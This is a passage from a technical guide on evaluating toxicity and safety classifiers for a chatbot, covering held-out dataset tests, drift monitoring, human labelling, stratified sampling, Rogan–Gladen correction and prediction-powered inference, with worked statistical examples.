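A team with only one collection can make the split between training and test data harder. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a software library that includes 14 ways to do this. Their sentiment classifier had a balanced accuracy of 89.3% on a random split of film-review sentences, but only about 60% when the most unusual sentences went into the test set. Even with a hard split, a team still needs to test on new text. Søgaard and colleagues trained systems on shorter sentences and tested them on the longest ones, and on five of the seven tasks the results were still better than on new samples. The researchers recommend several independent test sets.

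### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A team with several labelled collections can hold back a whole one for testing. With five, it trains the classifier on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each collection has been the test set once. In each round, it must choose the threshold and all other settings without using the test collection. The team can then train the final version on all five. The worst of the five results matters as much as the average, since the next kind of text may be just as unfamiliar.

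*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this test to classifiers that label prompts as malicious or benign, using numbers that a language model computes as it processes each prompt. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on random portions of the same datasets, gave an AUC of 0.996. Leaving out one dataset at a time gave 0.912, so ordinary cross-validation had inflated the AUC by 0.084. Across four language models, the inflation ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

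Results on individual datasets differed widely from the average. For the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was between 1 and 25 percentage points lower when the classifier had not trained on that dataset. At the same threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of a benign dataset of general instructions and 17.4% of a benign dataset of business emails. If a company switched such a metric from general instructions to business emails, the reported rate could rise by 17 percentage points even if none of the prompts were malicious.

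The gap arises partly because a classifier can score well by recognising where a text came from. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so any sign of origin, such as email formatting, also indicated the label. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 89% of the time from the same numbers. Seven standard remedies changed average accuracy on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to removing the gap. Fomin cautions that the test is too lenient if the datasets were collected in similar ways, and can be too lenient or too harsh if they do not resemble real traffic.

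A left-out dataset may also use the label differently. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, trained BERT on one of three hate-speech collections and tested it on the other two. AUC averaged only 0.672 over the six combinations. The collections define hate differently, so some of the apparent errors may be correct under the definition the classifier learned. A team should therefore read a sample from each collection and relabel any text its own policy would label differently, so that it doesn't mistake a disagreement about policy for a weakness in the classifier.

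Teams that use a ready-made classifier can test it on text that its developers did not use. *HateBench* (2025) reports that Detoxify's performance declined markedly on datasets outside its training data. Unused text is sometimes hard to find. *HateBench* also reports that OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 0.999 on HateCheck, and suggests that the service may have been trained on that dataset. A team can avoid this problem by using its own recent text, labelled by its own staff.

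### Writing minimal pairs for one's own product

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one detail, chosen so that the team knows in advance whether the label should change. CheckList and HateCheck apply similar ideas to general text, but a team can write pairs based on its own product's output. The following set is for a home insurer's chatbot. For the fourth pair, the source document reads, "Customers must file claims within 30 days of the damage."

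| Metric and detail | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, reported insult | "Your neighbour is an idiot." (toxic) | "Your neighbour called you an idiot." (harmless) |
| Toxicity, mention of a group | "The policy covers the library's roof." (harmless) | "The policy covers the mosque's roof." (harmless) |
| Sentiment, negation | "Customers were happy with the repair." (positive) | "Customers were not at all happy with the repair." (negative) |
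| Support, changed fact | "You have 30 days from the damage to claim." (supported) | "You have 30 days from the repair to claim." (unsupported) |
| Sentiment, polite opening | "The policy excludes floods." (neutral) | "Great question! The policy excludes floods." (neutral) |

The writer starts from a real answer, changes as little as possible and notes the expected labels. A colleague then labels both texts without seeing those notes. If they disagree, the policy may be unclear. For the last pair, for example, the team must decide whether a stock compliment counts as positive sentiment.

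A classifier passes a pair only if it labels both texts correctly. A classifier that flags every text containing the word "idiot" gets half of the texts in the first row right but fails the pair. Where the label should stay the same, the team should also compare the scores. If "mosque" raises the toxicity score from 0.05 to 0.40, both texts stay below a threshold of 0.7, but the same word could push a borderline answer over it.

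Twenty pairs of each kind are enough to reveal a frequent error but not to rule out an occasional one, since a classifier that passes all 20 could still fail up to about 14% of similar pairs. The pairs also have to stay out of the training data. *xList-Hate* (2026), for example, uses HateCheck only for evaluation.

### Watching for change without labels

After release, new text arrives every day without labels. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) look for a shift by statistically comparing two samples, one from a reference period and one from current use. The changes a team can detect depend on what it compares.

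#### Length, language and source

The simplest monitor records each text's length, language and source, such as the product or the chatbot version it came from. It raises an alarm when the average length, or the share of texts in a given language or from a given source, changes more than it usually does from week to week.

The main advantage of tracking a classifier's flag rate separately for each language is that an alarm points to a likely cause. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 2% of English answers and 6% of German ones. If the German share of the traffic grows from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 2.4% to 3.2%, although neither language's rate has changed. Separate rates make this clear, but they don't show whether the German flags are correct.

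This monitor misses any change in the content of texts if their length, language and source stay the same. It can also miss a change in how these properties combine. If long German answers replace short ones while long English answers become short, the overall shares of long answers and German answers may both stay the same. In a simulation with tabular data, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) weakened the link between an input and the outcome a classifier had to predict. The classifier became much less accurate, but tests of each variable separately did not reliably detect the change.

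#### A classifier that tells old text from new

A team can train a second classifier to guess whether a text comes from the reference period or the current one. Rabanser and colleagues train it on half of the texts from each period and test it on the other half. If its accuracy is significantly above 50%, the two sets of texts differ. The texts the classifier most confidently labels as current are good to read first, since they show what has changed.

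With enough text, however, harmless differences also trigger the alarm. On 20,000 test texts, an accuracy of 51% is statistically significant. In one experiment by Larson and Shah, the second classifier separated two sets of film-review sentences with an AUC of 0.995, yet the sentiment classifier did no worse than with a random split. The sentences differed mainly in length, averaging 7 words in one set and 15 in the other, and the sentiment classifier handled short and long sentences about equally well. A sensible alarm threshold is therefore the second classifier's accuracy at telling two ordinary months apart, plus a margin.

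The method is weak at detecting changes in rare properties. Suppose the share of toxic answers doubles from 0.5% to 1% and nothing else changes. The best strategy is to guess "new" for every toxic answer and "old" for all other answers. This is right for 1% of the new answers and 99.5% of the old ones, an average of 50.25%. That is hard to distinguish from chance with fewer than about 100,000 test texts. The method also cannot detect a change in policy, because the texts stay the same.

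#### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder computes to represent a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of the distance between two samples of embeddings, is the average similarity within the old sample plus the average similarity within the new sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two. It is close to zero if the samples are alike. To set the alarm level, the team repeatedly mixes the two samples, splits the mixture at random and records how large the distance becomes by chance.

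Real prompts shift a great deal on such measures. Seegmiller and Preum used one called MAUVE, which is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples of English prompts scored 0.96 on average. Samples from different periods, all within about a year, scored 0.54, and samples from different regions scored only 0.05. An alarm triggered by every such difference would go off almost constantly.

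A larger distance often comes with worse performance. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on others, and most of its distance measures correlated with the results. But the link is too unreliable to replace a test. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), several standard detectors reacted strongly to shifts in four tabular datasets where accuracy had fallen by less than five points. Embedding distance also misses changes that the encoder represents poorly, such as a new coded insult, and understates changes that affect only a few texts.

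#### The histogram of scores

A team already has the classifier's scores, so it can compare their distribution with the one from the reference period. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two periods in the share of scores below any single cut-off. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments on images, tests on a classifier's outputs detected shifts best.

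In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this monitor on four safety classifiers. It compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference, and its alarm level was set using simulated traffic without a shift. Over 800 runs, it correctly detected 86.8% of the shifts, taking about 40 texts on average with the shorter window. But the shifts mostly replaced benign prompts with harmful ones, a far larger change than most products experience. If the share of toxic texts doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the monitor's statistic would change by at most half a percentage point, less than the weight of a single score in a window of 100. False alarms were also 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic unless Leong reset the alarm level using similar traffic.

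A classifier's scores can stay stable while more toxic text gets past it. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older news comments and tested it on newer ones. The share of comments it flagged fell by 0.1 points and the average score barely moved, but the toxic comments it missed rose by 1.2 points as a share of all comments. When they trained it on Jigsaw's comments and tested it on a collection of deliberately difficult hate speech, the flag rate rose by 16.5 points and missed toxic comments rose by 13.1 points on the same measure. That measure can rise because the classifier misses a larger share of toxic comments or because there are more of them to miss. Either way, a team that tracked only the flag rate would not have known how much toxicity the classifier was missing.

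#### Accuracy estimated from confidence

A two-label classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. If those probabilities are calibrated, their average equals the expected accuracy, so a team can estimate accuracy on new text without labelling it. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a variant that starts with the accuracy on older, labelled text and subtracts the drop in average confidence from that text to the new text.

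Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a different calculation in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose a team's classifier is 92% accurate on labelled reference texts. The team finds the confidence level that 92% of those texts exceed, say 0.81. If only 87% of this month's texts exceed 0.81, the estimated accuracy is 87%. On a range of image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The team can set an alarm for when the estimate falls below an acceptable level.

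Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method works for every kind of shift. In their example, the same unlabelled data could result from a change in the inputs or a change in prevalence, and the classifier's true error rate would differ between the two. The estimate is also unreliable when a classifier makes new errors with high confidence. This problem is common because, as *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) points out, models calibrated on old data often lose their calibration when the inputs change.

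Even a correct accuracy estimate may be of little use for a metric. For the chatbot with 0.5% toxic answers, a drop of about one point in accuracy raised the reported toxicity rate by more than 40%.

### High confidence after simulated drift

Some safety classifiers take a language model's embeddings as input. If the developers update the language model, the embeddings change, but the classifier stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They used a classifier trained on news comments, half of them toxic, and added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier.

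AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, while accuracy dropped to 51.7%. A team that used average confidence to estimate accuracy would have overestimated it by 21 points. The classifier's confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of its errors.

The study illustrates how badly confidence can mislead, but it does not show that ordinary model updates have this effect. The drift was artificial noise, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. The noise was also much larger than they suggest. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree. In their main formula, however, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about

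0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The original embedding has length 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to it. The noise therefore turns the embedding by the angle whose tangent is 0.60, about 31 degrees. By the same calculation, a noise level of 0.01, below which they found little damage, turns it by about 17 degrees.

A turn of 1 degree would be consistent with another variant in the paper, which moves every embedding by 0.02 in the same direction. The paper also reports a collapse for larger drifts of this kind, but that result is hard to explain. Because the classifier is linear, shifting all embeddings equally changes all its raw scores by nearly the same amount, so their order, and therefore the AUC, should hardly change.

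### Why a changed flag rate needs labels

Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 10,000 weekly answers are toxic. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 356 answers that week. If it flags 512 some weeks later, two very different changes could explain the increase.

| | Before | More toxic answers | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Toxic answers flagged | 160 | 320 | 160 |
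| Harmless answers flagged | 196 | 192 | 352 |
| All flags | 356 | 512 | 512 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 45% | 63% | 31% |

In the first case, toxicity has doubled and the classifier works as before. In the second, the chatbot is no more toxic than it was, but the classifier's specificity has fallen to 96.4%. The flag rate is 5.12% in both cases, and the histogram may not distinguish them either, because the new false alarms can receive the same scores as toxic answers.

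One flag rate is not enough to work out both the prevalence and the two error rates, so *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) calculates prevalence using error rates from labelled data. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest labelling the texts that look most unlike the old ones and checking the classifier's accuracy on them. This finds new errors efficiently, but the most unusual texts do not represent the whole traffic, so the error rate on them is not the metric's overall error rate.

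A small random sample of the flagged answers would be enough for the two cases in the table. Among 100 of them, a reader would find about 63 toxic answers in the first case and about 31 in the second, and either count would usually vary by less than ten due to chance. To learn how many toxic answers the classifier misses, the team also has to label some of the answers it did not flag.

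## Labelling a sample by hand and correcting the reported rate

Suppose the team in the running example can pay people to label 2,000 of the chatbot's 100,000 answers. The classifier flagged 400 toxic answers and 1,990 harmless ones and missed 100 toxic ones, so the reported rate is 2.39% and the true rate is 0.5%. The team can estimate the true rate directly from the labels, or use them to measure the classifier's errors and correct the reported rate.

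### Choosing which answers to label

The simplest design is a random sample. On average, 2,000 random answers include ten toxic ones, but the number will usually be anywhere between 4 and 16, which gives estimates from 0.2% to 0.8%. The standard error, a measure of the typical chance error, is

√(0.005 × 0.995 / 2,000) = 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points

This estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, but it is imprecise. If toxicity rose by half next month, a second sample of the same size would probably not show the increase clearly.

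The classifier can make the labels go further if the team uses it to choose what people read. Suppose the team draws 1,000 answers at random from the flagged ones and 1,000 from the unflagged ones. People will find about 167 toxic answers in the flagged sample and about one in the unflagged sample. Flagged answers make up only 2.39% of the traffic, so the team has to weight each result by its group's share:

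2.39% × 0.167 + 97.61% × 0.001 = 0.50%

The standard error is now 0.10 points. A purely random sample would need about 4,700 labels to match that. The method used here is called stratified sampling, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes it for online platforms that have to report how much harmful content they miss. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people assign every label used in the estimate.

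#### Why unflagged answers need labels

Labelling unflagged answers is worthwhile even if only one in 1,000 turns out to be toxic, because labels on flagged answers show only that the classifier caught about 400 toxic answers. The true rate is 0.5% if it missed 100 others and 2% if it missed 1,600, and the flagged answers could look exactly the same in both cases. Medical researchers face this problem when only patients who test positive get a confirming examination, which Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes as the usual practice.

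When toxicity is rare, labelling the flagged answers is enough to estimate the classifier's specificity. Nearly all of the 100,000 answers are harmless, so 1,990 false flags mean the classifier wrongly flags about 2% of harmless answers, whether it missed 100 toxic ones or 1,600. Estimating how many it missed requires labelling unflagged answers too.

Toxic answers that the classifier misses also cause most of the remaining uncertainty. Each toxic answer found in the unflagged sample represents about 98 answers in the traffic and adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. In 36% of such samples, people would find no toxic answers, so the estimate would be about 0.40% and the classifier would appear to miss nothing. The team should then also report that up to about 0.3% of the unflagged answers could still be toxic, since a sample of 1,000 can contain none even at that rate. Meta similarly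 publishes only an upper limit on the prevalence of violations that people very rarely see on its platforms.

#### Dividing the labels between groups

A team that finds flagged answers more interesting might label 1,800 of them and 200 unflagged ones. The standard error would be 0.22 points, worse than with a random sample. The best split is about 440 flagged and 1,560 unflagged answers, which gives a standard error of 0.09 points. This split follows Neyman allocation, which makes the number of labels in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. The team doesn't know these standard deviations in advance, so it has to guess them from the classifier's scores or a small pilot.

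Such guesses can go wrong, as Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used datasets that were already fully labelled by people, so they could compare each estimate with the correct answer. In one dataset, 19 systems had answered 1,000 questions each, and people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by an automatic score and drew 250 labels per system. When they gave fewer labels to groups in which the scores looked certain, the mean squared error fell for 13 systems, by up to 50%, and rose for six, by up to 72%. In the worst case, the top group got 5 labels instead of 25 because its scores were almost 1, but people had judged only 77% of its answers to be supported.

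Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting by grouping answers by score and labelling the same proportion of each group. For a property as rare as toxicity, this would give only 48 flagged answers out of 2,000 and a standard error of 0.15 points. Splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged answers is much better here, and it still leaves plenty of labels for the unflagged ones.

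The team can also use scores to divide the unflagged answers. Suppose 5,000 of them score just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 missed toxic answers. With 600 labels for flagged answers, 450 for these borderline ones and 950 for the rest, the standard error would be about 0.06 points. The team would usually find no toxic answers among those 950, so it should again state how many the rest could contain.

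#### Sampling by score

A team can also give every text its own chance of selection instead of forming groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, which estimates the share of daily views that go to policy-violating content. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a classifier's risk score, plus a small constant so that low-scoring items can still be selected. Each selected item is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels.

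With this method, the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples was 6 to 11 times as high as when the company sampled by views alone. In a simulation, the method narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But when the researchers put more emphasis on the score by raising it to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

The simulation also included a classifier that became worse at separating violating items from harmless ones. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but its interval widened by 27% when the deterioration was moderate and by 63% when it was severe. A classifier can therefore get worse without creating a false trend if the team uses it to help choose the sample rather than counting its flags.

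### Writing guidelines for labellers

The labels determine what the metric means, so the guidelines have to settle cases on which reasonable people would disagree. For toxicity, these include quoted insults, villains in fiction, reclaimed slurs and mild swearing. A rule such as "an answer that quotes an insult in order to criticise it is harmless" is more useful with two examples, one harmless and one toxic. The guidelines should also specify whether people judge the answer alone or together with the user's question, because extra context can change the label, as dialect information did in the study by Sap and colleagues.

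A pilot shows where the labelling guidelines are unclear. Two people separately label the same 100 answers, including many flagged ones, because 100 random answers would probably contain no toxic ones. They discuss each disagreement, revise the guidelines and try again on 100 new answers. Once the guidelines are clear enough, the team records their version number with every label. If the policy changes later, the team can relabel part of an old sample under the new rules to measure how much of the change in the rate comes from the policy.

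Labellers should not know whether the classifier flagged an answer, so the team can mix flagged and unflagged answers and hide the scores. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which uses a language model to check other models' product recommendations against a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the checking model's verdict and so biased the human labels towards it. This bias makes an automatic checker look more accurate than it is.

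It also helps to include some answers that experts have already labelled. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "golden set" of this kind, which Pinterest uses to test automatic labellers. Such a set can also show when a human labeller has become stricter or more lenient.

### Measuring disagreement

Two people should label at least part of the sample independently. Suppose both read the same 2,000 random answers and each marks ten as toxic, but they have only five of those answers in common.

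| | Second person: toxic | Second person: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First person: toxic | 5 | 5 |
| First person: harmless | 5 | 1,985 |

They agree on 99.5% of the answers, which sounds excellent, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them considered toxic. Two people who each marked ten answers at random would agree about 99.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance:

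kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.99500 − 0.99005) / (1 − 0.99005), or about 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for larger groups of labellers, even when not everyone has labelled every text.

Kappa depends on prevalence as well as on the labellers, so the same two people could get a higher value on a sample with more toxic answers. The team should therefore publish the table of counts along with kappa. It can also calculate the toxicity rate under different rules, which in this example gives 0.25% if both people have to call an answer toxic and 0.75% if one is enough. That range matters to a reader as much as the sampling error, and a larger sample will not narrow it.

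Careless mistakes differ from real disagreement, and for a rare property they mostly push the rate up. If people mislabel one harmless answer in 1,000, they add 0.1 percentage points to a true rate of 0.5%. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, the same error rate would make about half of all positive labels wrong. Rereading every answer labelled toxic takes little work because there are so few. But that check can only lower the rate, so someone should also reread some of the answers labelled harmless. In the stratified sample, each unflagged answer labelled toxic adds 0.1 points, so it makes sense to have three people read each one.

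### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the team knows how often the classifier errs, it can work backwards from the reported rate. Collecting the terms of the reported-rate formula that contain the prevalence gives

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Subtracting the first part and dividing by the bracket gives

prevalence = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

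Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In the running example, it recovers the true rate:

(0.0239 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0039 / 0.78 = 0.5%

The correction depends heavily on the specificity. In the earlier case where specificity falls to 97% but the team still uses the old 98%, the formula gives 0.01385 / 0.78, or 1.8%. Using 97% would again give 0.5%. If specificity has instead risen to 98.5%, the old value produces an impossible rate of −0.14%.

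#### Error rates based on few labels

Both error rates are estimated from labelled samples, so they have sampling error. With 2,000 random labels, the standard error of the specificity is about 0.3 points, which alone adds 0.4 points of uncertainty to the corrected rate. Including the other sources, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.41 points, more than twice the standard error the team would get by counting the toxic answers in the same sample.

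*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for the MovieLens catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had more labels. It used an automatic judge to find similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers, then corrected the judge's reported rate using a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. Negative corrected rates were set to zero. Three errors in 94 dissimilar pairs are consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. If the judge had called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would have been 8%, but uncertainty about the specificity alone would have allowed anything from 1% to 11%. The study accounted for uncertainty in both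 error rates in its confidence intervals by repeatedly simulating new values for them. It assumed that the error rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs.

Dobi and colleagues leave Pinterest's rates uncorrected while the labeller's false-positive rate is small. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. The toxicity classifier in the running example is far above this threshold, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a reported rate of 2.39%.

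#### When people alone do better

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to large language models that grade other models' answers. They used data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They estimated a judge's error rates from 10% of the human choices, then corrected the judge's estimates of how often each of six models won. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

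However, a simple average of the human choices would have been more precise. None of the seven judges examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an average of the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, one judge was accurate enough.

By their formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% before the correction can beat human labels, and at 85% it does so only when the true rate is close to 50%. At a true rate of 0.5%, both must be at least 99.5%. A team that already has labels from this month's traffic would therefore rarely use them for a Rogan–Gladen correction of a rare property. The correction is more useful for applying known error rates to text that nobody has labelled.

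### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels to measure the classifier's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Its plain form takes the classifier's average over all answers and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = reported rate on all answers − (reported rate on labelled answers − human rate on labelled answers)

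In a typical random sample of 2,000 answers, the classifier flags 48 and people label ten as toxic. The classifier's count is therefore too high by 38 answers, or 1.90 percentage points, and subtracting this from the reported rate of 2.39% gives an estimate of 0.49%. If the team draws the labelled answers at random, the estimate is right on average even when the classifier is biased.

The corrected estimate can still be very noisy. Of the 48 flags, 40 are false alarms. Another sample might contain 50 false alarms by chance, and the estimate would then be −0.01%, even if people found the same number of toxic answers, ten. The standard error is 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits the variance into two parts, one from the classifier's output on the unlabelled texts and one from its errors on the labelled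 texts. With 100,000 answers, the first part is tiny, but the second is large here because the classifier makes about four times as many errors as there are toxic answers.

#### The weighted form

*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the classifier can move the estimate:

estimate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (reported rate on all answers − reported rate on labelled answers)

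A weight of 1 gives the plain form, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so the team can choose the one that gives the least noise. In the example, the best weight is about 0.17, the difference between the share of toxic texts among flagged answers (16.7%) and unflagged ones (0.1%). The sample with 50 false alarms now gives

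0.50% + 0.17 × (2.39% − 2.90%) = 0.41%

The standard error is 0.15 points, only slightly below the 0.16 from labels alone. With the best weight and plenty of unlabelled text, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the classifier's flags and the human labels. Here the correlation is 0.36, so the variance falls by only 13%.

The same classifier is much more useful when the property is common. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for 2,000 randomly sampled texts labelled by hand and a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

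| True prevalence | Labels alone | Plain form | Weighted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

At a prevalence of 10%, the weighted form makes 2,000 labels as informative as about 5,300 would be without the classifier. A team measuring negative sentiment or unsupported claims could often gain this much with an accurate enough classifier, but accuracy on real data may be much lower. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's choices between chatbot answers with people's choices. The two sets of choices matched 68.3% of the time, but their correlation was only 0.18, which would reduce the variance by about 3%.

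#### Evidence from model evaluation

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples from the same source, the plain form is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge, and the best weighted form is more precise still. They then tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using about 41 to 49 human labels per pair and two language models as judges. These are the average widths of the 90% confidence intervals for the win rate:

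| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 0.27–0.30 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

A win rate can only be between 0 and 1, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost useless. For some combinations of judge and models, the intervals for the uncorrected rates never contained the true win rate.

The comparison does not show that the judges saved any human work. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than even the weighted form's interval. With so few labels and such weak judges, the classifier's output adds little.

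Careful sampling can also provide most of the benefit before any correction is applied. After Liu and colleagues sorted texts into ten groups by score, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. In the running example, dividing 2,000 labels between flagged and unflagged answers in proportion to their numbers gives the same 0.15 points as the weighted form. Both methods remove the same source of noise, an unrepresentative number of flagged answers in the sample, so using both adds little.

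### Labels from an earlier month

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wide intervals because it can stay correct when the prevalence changes. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled texts have the same average error as the texts the team now measures, but that average depends on the prevalence. The table ignores chance errors and shows what would happen if the team kept using last month's labels.

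| This month | True rate | Reported rate | Rogan–Gladen | Plain form | Weighted form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Toxicity doubles | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Specificity falls to 97% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

When toxicity doubles, only Rogan–Gladen gives the right rate. The weighted estimate barely changes because it relies mostly on last month's human labels. For the same reason, it is the most accurate when specificity falls, even though it doesn't detect the fall.

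Lee and colleagues' argument therefore holds if the classifier treats toxic and harmless texts exactly as before. A new chatbot version that writes longer answers or quotes more insults can make that assumption false, and neither method can correct for this with old labels. To reduce the work of labelling new answers, the team can label flagged answers every month to track the specificity, and a larger sample of unflagged answers less often. Between those larger samples, it has to assume that the sensitivity has not changed.

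### Comparing two versions of a product

A team often cares less about the exact rate than about whether a new version is better than the old one. Suppose the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on versions A and B. Subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels the constant (1 − specificity) and leaves

difference in reported rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

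*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which evaluates safety models in drug discovery, derives the same result. As with a change in prevalence over time, the reported difference has the right sign but is too small. If 0.5% of A's answers and 0.3% of B's are toxic, the reported rates are 2.39% and 2.23%, so the reported difference is about 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.20. The relative distortion is much larger, because a 40% reduction in toxicity looks like a 6.5% reduction.

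#### Unequal error rates

If the error rates differ between versions, the constants no longer cancel. For two versions with the same true rate, the false difference between B and A is

prevalence × (sensitivity on B − sensitivity on A) + (1 − prevalence) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)

At a prevalence of 0.5%, a one-point gap in sensitivity creates a false difference of 0.005 points, while a one-point gap in specificity creates one of 0.995 points. Suppose version B explains racist remarks more often, and the specificity on its answers is 97.5% instead of 98%. Its reported rate would be 2.73%, so B would look worse than A even though it is 40% less toxic. To trust a reported difference of 0.16 points on its own, the team would have to know that the two specificities differ by much less than that.

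Correcting both versions with shared error rates can make such a mistake larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam-style biology questions with known answers. Two larger models judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

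| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Weighted form, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Using shared error rates made a wrong result much more wrong, with intervals far from zero. Both judges were far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a small value magnifies every error. The weighted form put the right model ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

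Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. This check can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

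#### One set of labels for hundreds of experiments

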